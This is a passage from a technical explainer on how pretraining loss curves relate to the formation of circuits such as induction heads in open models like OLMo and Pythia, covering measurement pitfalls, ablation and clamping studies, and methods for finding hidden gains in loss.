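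Ai2's labels are mostly accurate to within a billion tokens, but at least one appears to be wrong. The later instructions for Ai2's *OLMo*, which cover the OLMo 2 models, list four branches of the 13B model as ending at step 11,931. Three are labeled 100 billion tokens and the fourth is labeled 300 billion. At about 8.4 million tokens a step, 300 billion tokens would take nearly 35,800 steps, so the step number in the fourth label is probably a copying mistake.

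No conversion of units makes the loss of any two models comparable. A tokenizer that splits text into longer pieces produces fewer and harder predictions, so its loss per token tends to be higher. Dividing by the average number of bytes in a token, $b$, corrects for this:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{b\ln 2}$$

A model with a loss of 2.0 nats per token and 4.0 bytes per token has a loss of 0.72 bits per byte. Another with a loss of 2.2 nats and 4.6 bytes per token has 0.69, so it predicts the text better despite its higher loss per token. Converting to bits per byte doesn't make losses comparable when the texts differ, because some text is easier to predict. The 1.718 nats in the OLMo 1.7 annealing log and the 2.086 in the Twin log come from different data at different stages of training, so the gap is weak evidence of which model is better.

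The cleanest solution is to match both the tokenizer and the data. Hall did this in *Olmo 7B Replication*, an attempt by Marin, an open project for building language models, to reproduce OLMo 7B. The replication used OLMo's tokenizer and the Dolma 1.7 dataset with a nearly identical architecture, and Hall plotted the loss against tokens. Even when the data match, the loss values in published curves may have been shifted. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* shifted two older curves by fixed amounts, estimated from 41 matching steps, to make them easier to compare on a chart. Such a shift doesn't change when a bump occurs, but it would invalidate any claim that a circuit appears at a particular loss.

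### How smoothing moves a date

The loss of a single batch is noisy. In *Reversible Foundations*, the released checkpoint had a loss of 1.790 at its own step and an average of 1.780 over the last hundred. Charting tools often reduce the noise with an exponential moving average:

$$s_t = \beta s_{t-1} + (1-\beta)L_t$$

Each smoothed value $s_t$ mixes the new loss $L_t$ with the previous smoothed value, so it lags the raw loss by an average of $\beta/(1-\beta)$ logged points. With $\beta = 0.99$ and a log entry every ten steps, the lag is 990 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia 1B. The strongest induction head in that model may have formed between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so this much smoothing could make a feature of the loss that came before the head formed appear to come after it.

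An average centred on each step has no overall delay, but it spreads a change in both directions, so a fall in the loss seems to begin earlier than it did. This can look like an early warning. It is safest to date changes in the loss from the raw curve, or to smooth the circuit measure in the same way, though there are rarely enough checkpoints to smooth it.

Smoothing can also hide a short feature altogether. If a bump of height $h$ lasts $b$ steps and the average covers $w$ steps, with $w$ larger than $b$, the bump's height shrinks to about

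$$h\,\frac{b}{w}$$

Zhao and colleagues summarise most loss curves as averages over windows of 2% of the planned run. That is reasonable for forecasting the rest of the curve, but in a run of 2 trillion tokens each window covers 40 billion tokens. The first average would include the whole period in which induction heads form and hide any changes within it. Even in a 2,000-step average, a bump of 0.05 nats that lasts 200 steps would shrink to 0.005 nats.

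### Missing checkpoints and easy correlations

The loss log starts at the first step, but the saved weights may start much later. For OLMoE, the steepest part of the loss curve comes before the first public checkpoint. An overlay should leave this part of the circuit plot empty, as Xu's charts do. A line drawn from zero at the start of training to the first measured value would show a gradual rise that nobody observed. A straight line between later checkpoints can also make a sudden change look gradual.

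With few checkpoints, the loss and a circuit measure will nearly always correlate. Suppose there are ten checkpoints, the loss falls by the same amount between each pair, and a circuit goes from absent to complete between checkpoints $k$ and $k+1$. The correlation between the two is

$$r = -\sqrt{\frac{3k(10-k)}{99}}$$

The correlation $r$ is −0.80 if the circuit appears after the third checkpoint, −0.87 if it appears after the fifth, and −0.80 if it appears after the seventh. A strong correlation is therefore almost guaranteed and carries hardly any information about when the circuit formed.

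More checkpoints help less than one might expect, because neighbouring values in both series are similar (they are autocorrelated). For two such series without a trend, a common approximation for the number of independent observations is

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,\frac{1-\rho_1\rho_2}{1+\rho_1\rho_2}$$

where $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the correlations between neighbouring values in each series. With 150 checkpoints and both values at 0.97, the result is about five. An ordinary significance test would treat all 150 as independent and report far too much confidence. A study of retrieval heads, which comes up again under heads that appear late, declines to infer an order of events from its series.

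Comparing changes between checkpoints is a better test than comparing levels because it removes the shared trend. But a single run contains only one formation of a given circuit, however many checkpoints it has. Stronger evidence comes from several runs in which the circuit forms at different times. If the loss feature moves with the circuit from run to run, coincidence is much less likely. Branches that share an early history don't count as separate runs for this purpose, and Zhao and colleagues correctly resample whole lineage components when they estimate uncertainty.

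### Recomputing the loss at each checkpoint

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by loading every checkpoint and measuring its loss on the same held-out text. Merrill (2024), in *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, used a similar method to measure internal activations. He passed 500 validation documents, each cut to at most 2,048 tokens, through every checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model. He could also have computed each document's loss from the same passes.

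Evaluating every checkpoint of a small model takes little compute. Running a million tokens through a model with a billion parameters takes about $2\times10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, so 154 checkpoints need about $3\times10^{17}$. A modern graphics card could do that in roughly an hour, and downloading the weights may well take longer.

| | Logged training loss | Recomputed held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
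| Points in time | every step, or every few steps | saved checkpoints only |
| Text | a different batch each time | the same text each time |
| Restarts | need joining | cause no ambiguity |
| Detail | usually one average | any token, document or position |
| Removing heads | impossible afterwards | possible |

Evaluating every checkpoint on the same text matters because much of the noise in the logged loss comes from differences between batches. A document that is hard to predict raises the loss at every checkpoint, so its effect mostly cancels out of the comparison. To reproduce the logged curve, the text should also come from the training distribution.

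Recomputing the loss also lets researchers measure it on altered models, whereas the ordinary loss curve covers only the intact model. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) took Pythia models of three sizes and replaced each head's contribution with an average that ignores the context. This barely changed the loss on real text early in training, but it began to raise the loss around the onset of induction, which indicates that the models had started to depend on context-specific computation.

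The main weakness of recomputing the loss at checkpoints is that it misses any bump that rises and falls between two of them, so the log is still needed to study short features. The best approach is to use both, since the recomputed values can also be used to check the joined log. The gap between the two should change slowly, and a sudden change at a restart suggests either a wrong join or a change in the training data.

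### Open models with usable logs

Ai2's OLMo models have the most complete public record of those discussed here. For the original 1B, 7B and Twin models, Ai2 published W&B logs, lists of intermediate checkpoints and files with the order of the training data. Researchers can use the order files to look up the exact text behind a loss spike. The record has gaps, though. According to the OLMo 7B model card in Ai2's *Add link to W&B logs*, an error destroyed a few checkpoints. For OLMo 1.7, Ai2 links separate groups of logs for the main run and the annealing.

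OLMo 2 has W&B logs for its 1B, 7B and 13B models and checkpoints at least every 1,000 steps. The step count restarts in the second stage of training, where each model splits into several branches with different data orders. Ai2 averaged the weights of three branches to make the final 7B model and four to make the final 13B. No single loss curve leads to the averaged weights, so their loss has to be recomputed. The final 1B model is the end of one branch. It also has a separate collection of early checkpoints, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, which probably makes it the best of these models for comparing the loss curve with the appearance of induction heads.

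Marin is the other good source. Its *Selected Experiment Reports* links W&B reports to public discussions of individual experiments, including cooldowns of its 8B model. These discussions may give the reason for a branch, which is often missing from the log. Marin also records its decision to use z-loss, so readers need to distinguish its total loss from its cross-entropy.

Zhao and colleagues also used logs from OLMoE and DCLM, a project on training data for language models. OLMoE's logs are of limited use for studying early circuits because it is missing checkpoints. Pythia has many more early checkpoints, and the loss can be recomputed from them without joining its logs.

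## Induction heads and the bump in the loss curve

The best evidence that a loss curve can show a circuit forming comes from Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic. They studied 34 transformers, ranging from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. In every ordinary model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in the same window of training as the bump in the loss curve.

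The "bump" is a period when the loss falls more steeply than it did before or does afterwards. The name is slightly misleading because the loss doesn't rise. Olsson and colleagues report that this is the only part of training where the curve stops being convex, meaning that its slope stops flattening.

### What changes in the window

Tokens late in a text are usually easier to predict than early ones, because the model has more context to use. Olsson and colleagues based their in-context learning score on this difference:

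$$\mathrm{ICL} = L_{500} - L_{50}$$

The score is $L_{500} - L_{50}$, the average loss at the 500th token minus the average loss at the 50th. If the loss is 2.6 nats at token 50 and 2.2 at token 500, the score is −0.4. In models with more than one layer, the score was within 0.15 nats of zero until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, reached roughly −0.4 by 5 billion, and stayed there for the rest of training. The final value was about the same for a two-layer model as for the 13-billion-parameter one. Larger models predict better at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens.

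The prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply in the same window. In the one-layer model, which can't form induction heads, the score barely moved and the loss curve had no bump. The small models' loss curves first separated from the one-layer model's at the bump.

These measurements are less independent than they look. The in-context learning score is a difference between two losses, so it's not surprising that it changes when the loss does. Olsson and colleagues also used the slope of this score to set the boundaries of the window. Of the three measurements, only the prefix-matching score comes from attention weights, so the important coincidence is that it changes at the same time as the other two.

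The losses on individual tokens make the connection more convincing. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter novel, most of the changes in loss across the window involved repeated tokens. The model became much better at predicting the last piece of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", a mistake an induction circuit would make because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" on both earlier occasions. One paragraph is only an anecdote, as the paper acknowledges, but faster learning overall wouldn't explain why some predictions got worse.

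### Moving the bump

To go beyond coincidence, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In their "smeared key" models, each head $h$ has one extra trainable number $\alpha^h$, which mixes the key at each position with the key at the position before:

$$k_j^h \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. In the earlier example of Greta Lindqvist, the key at "Lindqvist" now contains some of the key for "Greta". A head can therefore attend to "Lindqvist" by searching for "Greta", without a previous-token head in an earlier layer to copy information about "Greta" to that position.

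If induction heads cause the transition, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper models with smeared keys might go through it earlier. As predicted, the one-layer model with smeared keys went through the transition, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and the two-layer model with smeared keys went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

This is stronger evidence than a single run can give, but the experiment covered only one- and two-layer models, each trained once. Smeared keys also let a head use pairs of neighbouring tokens for other purposes, so some of the improvement in the loss may not have come from induction.

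The small models went through the transition at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and their learning rate was still rising to its full value until 1.5 billion tokens. This warm-up could have affected when the bump occurred, but the experiment also helps show that it can't be the whole cause, since the ordinary one-layer model had the same warm-up and no bump. The training schedule alone can still produce a small feature in a loss curve. At step 4,750, Anthropic reduced the weight decay, which keeps weights small, and the small models' loss curves all deviated slightly at that step.

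### Removing the heads

Ablation provides the most direct evidence. In small models made only of attention layers, Olsson and colleagues found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads, from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most other heads made the in-context learning score look better, apparently because the damaged models relied more on context for tokens that the intact models could predict without it.

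In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes a replication that measured how much of the loss the simple description of the circuit accounts for. It involved replacing the attention patterns in two-layer models with idealised versions. A pattern that attended only to the previous token prevented 99% of the increase in loss that removing the previous-token head would have caused. For the induction head, a simple rule that attended to the first token and to exact matches prevented about 65% of the increase. Matching on two preceding tokens instead of one added another 10%.

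The case is weaker for larger models. Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately between the attention layers. Removing a head can disturb these layers even if the head has no role in in-context learning. The paper therefore treats the ablations in small models with MLPs as only suggestive evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. It includes no ablations for the full-scale models because the computation required grows faster than model size. The paper estimates that a model ten times larger needs about 21 times as much computation.

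The remaining evidence is correlational and coarse, because the step count doubles between most of the full-scale models' few snapshots. The models that kept the same batch size have consecutive snapshots at 2.1 and 4.3 billion tokens, so only one falls in the window from 2.5 to 5 billion. Olsson and colleagues also suggest that a broader change could cause the transition. A model might learn at this point to combine heads in different layers, which would allow induction and several other mechanisms to form at once. In that case, the bump would still mark the formation of induction heads, but they would account for only part of the fall in loss.

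### A task that needs the circuit

Artificial tasks can remove this ambiguity by leaving the model no other good way to lower the loss. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on short sequences of images and labels. Each sequence contained images of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give that character's label. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so memorising them was useless.

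Guessing evenly among the five possible labels gives a loss of $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats. The model soon learned to guess between only the two labels in the sequence, which gives $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss stayed at this level for a long stretch. The induction circuit then formed and accounted for essentially all of the drop from there to nearly zero, as accuracy rose from 50% to 99.99%.

The drop involves more than one head, however. All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some extent. Accuracy was about 98% with only the strongest head left on, and also about 98% with only that head removed, so removing heads one at a time would make the circuit seem almost irrelevant. When Singh and colleagues trained models with just one active head in the second layer, every model eventually learned the task, but the drop came later. The extra heads seem to have sped up learning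 even though they added little to the finished model's accuracy.

### Parts that work only together

The long plateau and sudden drop follow from the circuit's structure. Looking back one token, finding the match and copying the answer are nearly useless on their own, so there is little pressure on any of them to improve while the others are poor. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model in which three quantities multiply together. In its simplest form, the loss and the speed at which gradient descent changes the first part are

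$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1-abc)\,bc$$

Each part is finished when it reaches 1. If all three start at 0.1, the small product $bc$ makes $a$ grow about 90 times more slowly than it would if $b$ and $c$ were already finished. The equations give the following course:

| Time | Value of each part | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.383 |
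| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.037 |

In the first half of this period, every part doubles, but the loss falls by only 1.4%. Most of the fall comes in the last sixth. If $b$ and $c$ are fixed at 1 from the start, $a$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9 in 2.2 units of time, and the loss falls fastest at the beginning. The drop is abrupt because the parts are multiplied together, as no part changes suddenly on its own.

To test whether a real induction circuit behaves this way, Singh and colleagues "clamped" parts of it in the version with one active head in the second layer. Throughout training, they replaced the activity of chosen components with what a finished circuit would produce and let the model learn the rest.

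| Supplied in finished form | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | Matching and copying the answer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 |
| Copying the answer | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 |
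| The first layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |
| The first layer and matching | Copying the answer | Smooth fall |

In the second row, a head that attended perfectly to the previous token from the first step made little difference, because the model still had to learn to carry that token's identity forward and use it. A high previous-token score can therefore exist long before the loss drops, which matters when dating circuits by attention patterns.

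Clamping also let Singh and colleagues identify which part caused a delay. Matching alone took longer to learn when the data had more kinds of character, and copying alone took much longer when there were more possible labels. Both changes appeared mainly as a later drop in the ordinary loss curve, so they couldn't have been told apart from that curve. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might delay induction heads in language models too, by making copying harder, but they didn't test this.

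*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) derives a similar picture from a different simplified model, in which two numbers set how strongly the first layer favours the previous token, $\delta$, and how strongly the second favours matches, $\beta$. The predicted loss is flat when both are near zero and falls off a cliff when both are around 1. At the 100th position, the previous token's share of attention is

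$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{99+e^{\delta}}$$

which is only 2.7% when $\delta = 1$, compared with 1% for a head that attends evenly. If this carries over to real models, the loss could begin to drop while the first head still looks almost untrained, and a high threshold for the attention pattern would date the circuit too late. The analysis assumes that the model's other weights adjust almost instantly, so this is a possibility to check rather than an established result.

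### Which part comes first

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the sequence mathematically for another task with items and labels. Their simplified two-layer model has $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of the vectors that represent items and labels. They proved that training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways. The proof assumes weights that start at zero, an exact average over all possible data, and data with no preferred direction. Weights from ordinary training also had the predicted structure.

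Only three of the 19 numbers became large. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the matching label, and the third passes that label to the output. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the loss followed nearly the same course, slightly faster, so the other 16 had evidently contributed little to the drop.

With only these three numbers free to change, and the correct label always in the last pair, Muşat and colleagues proved that they develop in reverse order:

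1. The output part comes first. Untrained attention returns an average of everything in the context, which includes the correct label, so passing it on lowers the loss a little.
2. The matching part follows. The untrained first layer already mixes a weak trace of each item into its label, and the second layer can learn to search for it.
3. The part that looks back one position comes last, and quickly, because the rest of the circuit can now use what it supplies.

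The first of these times grows in proportion to $N$, the number of pairs in the context, and the other two grow in proportion to $N^2$, so the full circuit takes about four times as long to form when the number of pairs doubles. The minimal model uses squared error instead of cross-entropy, so its loss values aren't in nats.

The order probably doesn't hold for ordinary text. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* that previous-token heads formed before induction heads in a small language model. A likely reason is that looking back one token helps predict common phrases even without an induction head, while in the artificial task it is useless until the other parts of the circuit can use the result.

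Longer circuits can produce a series of drops in the loss. In *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, Muşat (2024) trained models to follow chains such as "a = 3, b = a, c = b" back to the value. A 24-layer model with one head per layer had to report every link in a four-step chain, and Muşat tracked the loss for each link separately. Learning was slow for the first 450 of 800 epochs, then an induction circuit formed abruptly and the loss on the first link fell. Another head then reused this circuit to reach the second link, and two more heads extended it to the third and fourth, with the loss on each link falling as the head it needed appeared.

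In a larger set of 64 runs with five-step chains, the partial losses always fell in the order of the links. But when the models had to output only the last link of a three-step chain, all 64 runs failed. Without credit for the intermediate links, the heads apparently got too little training signal. A plateau in the loss is therefore poor evidence that a circuit will form, because the loss may never drop.

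### From artificial tasks to ordinary text

In these tasks, the loss stays on the plateau until the circuit forms. A language model can also learn many other things, such as word frequencies and common phrases, which keep its loss falling while the parts of the induction circuit develop. Its loss curve therefore shows a slower decline and then a bump, instead of a plateau and then a drop.

The bump is visible because repetition is so common in text. The in-context learning score improved by at least 0.25 nats during the transition, and 94% of the positions in Anthropic's 8,192-token contexts come after token 500. If those positions gained about as much as token 500 did, the average loss fell by roughly 0.25 nats more than it otherwise would have. That is about sixty times the 0.004 nats in the earlier example, where a mechanism helps at one position in a thousand.

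Whether open models have the same bump is much less certain. As Xu notes, the transition has become a standard reference point for claims about sudden changes in training, but later studies have mostly looked at the heads rather than the loss curve. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) used attention scores to place the transition in Pythia at about 2 billion tokens. They also found that the models' fit to human reading times peaked around the transition on three of four datasets, while the loss continued to fall. A measure other than loss may therefore mark the transition more clearly in these models.

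The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to settle the question. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), a study of how training examples affect a model at different stages, had to retrain a 14-million-parameter Pythia model to watch its induction heads form. The table compares the number of checkpoints in the relevant window, assuming the study kept Pythia's usual batch size.

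| Models | Spacing of saved copies | Window (billion tokens) | Copies in the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, small | 50 steps | 1 to 3 | about 40 |
| Anthropic, full-scale | doubling | 2.5 to 5 | 1 |
| Pythia, public | steps 512, 1,000, 2,000 | 1 to 3 | 2 |
| Pythia 14M, retrained | 100 steps | 1 to 3 | 10 |

Recomputing the loss at Pythia's public checkpoints could miss a large bump. Suppose the loss would normally fall by $c$ nats each time the number of tokens doubles. The fall per token then halves from one doubling to the next. If a bump adds an extra fall of $h$ nats in the second of two such intervals, the curve becomes steeper there only if

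$$\frac{c+h}{2} > c, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad h > c$$

With $c = 0.3$ and $h = 0.25$, the recomputed curve would still flatten steadily, so the convexity test would not detect the bump. On a logarithmic token axis, the loss would fall by 0.3 nats in one interval and 0.55 nats in the next. That change would be easier to spot, but two or three points would not be enough to tell whether induction heads or the end of warm-up had caused it.

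The training log for OLMo 1B is detailed enough, but the bump may already be over by the first public checkpoint. BLOOM, a large multilingual open model, may have the same problem, since Aoyama and Wilcox think its available checkpoints probably all come after the transition.

New training runs of small models would be a better test than more analysis of these checkpoints. Researchers could use the formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted for the timing of induction heads to choose batch sizes and context lengths that should make the heads form at very different steps. If they kept the warm-up the same in every run and logged the loss at each step, a bump caused by the circuit should shift with the step at which the heads form, while one caused by warm-up should occur at the same step in every run.

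## Why a circuit can form without a visible fall in loss

The bump that Olsson and colleagues linked to induction heads is visible because repetition is so common in text. Many other mechanisms help with far fewer tokens, so even a large gain on those tokens can be too small to see in the average loss. A circuit's parts can also develop before they improve any predictions, and until then they don't lower the loss. Measuring the loss only on the tokens a mechanism helps predict can reveal a gain hidden by averaging, but it can't detect parts that haven't yet changed any predictions.

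### How averaging dilutes a gain

If a mechanism lowers the loss by $g$ nats on a fraction $f$ of tokens and has no effect on the rest, the average loss falls by

$$\Delta L = f\,g$$

Reducing the loss by 0.5 nats on 3% of tokens lowers the average loss by 0.015 nats. The improvement on those tokens is large, since it multiplies the probability of the correct token by about 1.65. But the 0.015-nat drop is visible in the loss curve only if it stands out from both the noise between batches and the fall already under way.

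Pythia's batches hold 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens. If the average loss of a sequence has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, which is only a guess, the batch average has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{1024} \approx 0.016$ nats, about the size of the gain. Averaging over 100 steps reduces the noise to 0.0016 nats, so noise alone wouldn't hide the gain for long.

The background slope is a bigger problem because averaging doesn't remove it. Suppose the loss falls by $s$ nats each time the number of steps grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.72). Around step $t$ it falls by about $s/t$ nats per step. A circuit that forms over $d$ steps adds $fg/d$ to that, so it at least doubles the slope only if

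$$d \le \frac{t\,f g}{s}$$

In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) measured the loss of Pythia 160M on a fixed sample of the Pile, the text collection used to train the Pythia models. The loss fell from 3.73 nats at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, which gives an average $s$ of 0.46. At step 2,000, a circuit worth 0.015 nats would therefore have to form within about 66 steps to double the slope.

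Later in training, the background loss curve is much flatter. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that the loss of Pythia models falls roughly as a power of the number of steps, with exponents between 0.037 and 0.06. With an exponent of 0.05 and a loss of 2.4 nats, $s$ is 0.12. At step 100,000, the same circuit could take about 12,500 steps to form and still double the slope. Dilution therefore makes early circuits harder to see in the loss than late ones, provided that the log is detailed and nothing else changes. In practice, the learning rate usually changes too, and a kink in the curve isn't enough to establish what caused it.

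The product $fg$ also has to be net of any increases in loss that the circuit causes. If a circuit lowers the loss by 0.5 nats on 3% of tokens but raises it by 0.3 nats on another 3%, the average falls by only 0.006 nats. Induction heads also lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others, as the "Mrs Potter" example showed.

### A smooth curve made of small jumps

Michaud and colleagues explored whether the whole loss curve could consist of small, sudden gains. Their quantization model assumes that a network learns discrete skills, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently useful ones first. Skill number $k$ helps on a fraction of tokens

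$$p_k = \frac{k^{-(\alpha+1)}}{\zeta(\alpha+1)}$$

where $\zeta(\alpha+1)$ is the constant that makes the fractions add up to one. In the simplest version each token depends on one skill, and learning that skill lowers the token's loss from $b$ to $a$. After $n$ skills the average loss is

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

This is a smooth power law in $n$, although each token's loss changes in a single jump. The jumps are hard to see because they soon become tiny. The $n$th skill lowers the loss by $(b-a)p_n$, which is a fraction $\alpha/n$ of the loss that remains above $a$. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the hundredth skill removes only 0.4% of that remaining loss.

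The drops in loss also overlap in time. If the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to $1/p_k$, the model learns the $n$th skill at a step proportional to $n^{\alpha+1}$, so around the hundredth skill it learns a new one each time the run gets 1.4% longer. If each drop is spread over a tenth of the run so far, about seven are in progress at once.

Michaud and colleagues tested the model on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether three particular bits in a 100-bit string contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law. The loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, and because the drops came at different times, the average loss fell smoothly. The theory correctly predicted this pattern but underestimated how fast the loss would fall. With $\alpha = 0.4$, it predicted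 that the loss would scale as the number of steps to the power −0.29, but the measured exponent was about −0.45.

The evidence is weaker for real language models. The loss on some tokens drops abruptly at a particular model size, as the simple version predicts, but on most tokens it improves at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call these tokens "polygenic", meaning that several skills contribute to the prediction. This explanation is consistent with the theory, but gradual learning would produce the same pattern. The examples also compare finished models of different sizes, so they don't show how the loss changed during a single training run. Each model was trained only once, so some of the abrupt drops could be noise.

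They also looked for the skills directly, by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how their losses would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. Many groups made sense, such as tokens that continue a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with an exponent of about −1.24, compared with an expected −1.08, but the uncertainty is at least 0.2, so this is a loose check. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a theoretical comparison of several such models, finds that their model predicts the effect of model size well but usually predicts too low an exponent for the relation between loss and training steps, which is the one that matters for a loss curve.

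Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Their quantization model is best read as a proof that a smooth loss curve is compatible with many sudden changes, not as evidence that the changes in language models are sudden. The groups of tokens it produced have not been matched to circuits.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

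Searching for sudden changes in the loss of single tokens can fail for polygenic tokens, because several partial improvements can add up to a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tried to separate these improvements with a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation), which splits the loss both by example and by direction of movement in weight space.

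1. At regular intervals in training, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Keep each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones.
2. For each example $x$ and direction $b$, estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along $b$:

$$\Delta L_b(x) \approx \langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \text{a curvature term}$$

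3. Add up these changes over training, which gives one curve per example and direction.
4. For each direction, group the examples whose curves have similar shapes.

The first bracket measures how steeply the example's loss changes along $b$, and the second measures how far the weights $\theta$ moved along $b$. If two skills depend on the weights moving in different directions, a token that needs both skills has a separate curve for each.

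Kangaslahti and colleagues define the start of a breakthrough as the point where a curve accelerates most. A group has a *hidden* breakthrough if its average starting point comes after the ordinary loss curve has gone flat.

The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the output tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, which the model learned at different times, but did not isolate the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, only slightly above the 45% of random digit pairs that add up to ten or more. With POLCA, the best group reached 97%. The ordinary loss levelled off at about step 1,000, and 35.5% of the POLCA groups had breakthroughs after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss.

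The carrying result is more convincing than the 35.5% figure. The definition of a breakthrough picks one point on every curve and sets no minimum size, so a small late fluctuation can count if nothing larger came earlier. Ordinary loss curves nearly always have a large early drop, so the definition can almost never give them a late breakthrough. The printed formula also seems to have the wrong sign for a falling curve, because it selects the point where a drop levels off most sharply. If the code also selects that point, some of the breakthroughs may have begun before the plateau.

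The researchers then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model they had trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. In one direction, loss fell for a group of noun phrases that rename the noun before them, but rose for a group of similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list. The rises were generally smaller than the falls, but they offset part of the drop in average loss.

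POLCA finds groups of tokens and directions in weight space, but Kangaslahti and colleagues did not trace either to attention heads. The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints from a finished run. It discards directions in which the loss rose overall between the first and last checkpoints, so in its present form it can't give a warning during training.

### A behaviour that gets worse while the loss improves

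Dahiya and Blondin found a case where averaging hides a temporary failure. They used sentences like the Anna and Tom sentence from Xu's tests, in which Tom appears twice and the right continuation is Anna. Early in training, Pythia models temporarily favour the repeated name. At step 2,000, Pythia 160M favoured the right name in only 31.7% of sentences, compared with 50% by chance. Its loss on the Pile sample fell at every checkpoint around this point.

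The dip also occurred in all nine additional 160M runs that Dahiya and Blondin examined, which differed in random seed, data order or initial weights. The average low point was 27.7%.

Such sentences are so rare that improving on them barely changes the average loss. At the low point, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of 0.0238 and the correct name 0.0118. Raising the correct name's probability to 0.0238 would reduce the loss on that token by about 0.70 nats. If one token in 10,000 improved this much, the average loss would fall by 0.00007 nats.

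Besides rarity, the loss doesn't show the failure because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, regardless of how probable its closest rival is. The loss on the right name is near 10.8 nats in an untrained model, and a probability of 0.0118 corresponds to about 4.4 nats. By step 2,000, the probability of the right name had risen greatly, but that of the wrong name had risen even more. A loss curve for these sentences alone could therefore have fallen throughout the dip.

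Two mechanisms that developed at different times seem to be responsible. Dahiya and Blondin identified 21 heads in the 160M model that together favoured the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with averages shifted the preference towards the right name by 0.80 logits, about equal to the model's average bias of 0.75 logits towards the repeated name. A head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model was almost inactive at this stage. It gave the second mention of that name less than 1% of its attention at step 2,000 and 85% at step 3,000.

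Copying the suppressing head's final weights into the model from step 2,000 raised the share of sentences in which the model preferred the right name from 32% to 69%. The change closed 35% of the gap in average preference between the early and finished models, so other components must account for much of the recovery.

The suppressing head is a good example of a mechanism that formed quickly without an obvious change in the loss. However, loss was measured only every 1,000 steps around the dip. These measurements show that loss did not rise from one checkpoint to the next, but a small change in slope could have gone unnoticed.

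### When the parts form before the payoff

In the cases so far, the new mechanism improves some predictions, but the average loss hides the improvement. Part of a circuit can also form with little effect on predictions. Hoogland and colleagues found that the induction circuit formed in two stages in their language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The loss changed only slightly while the previous-token heads started to form, then fell as the rest of the circuit developed.

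They divided training into stages with the local learning coefficient, a measure of how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. Around a minimum of the loss, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of that minimum. Ignoring a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

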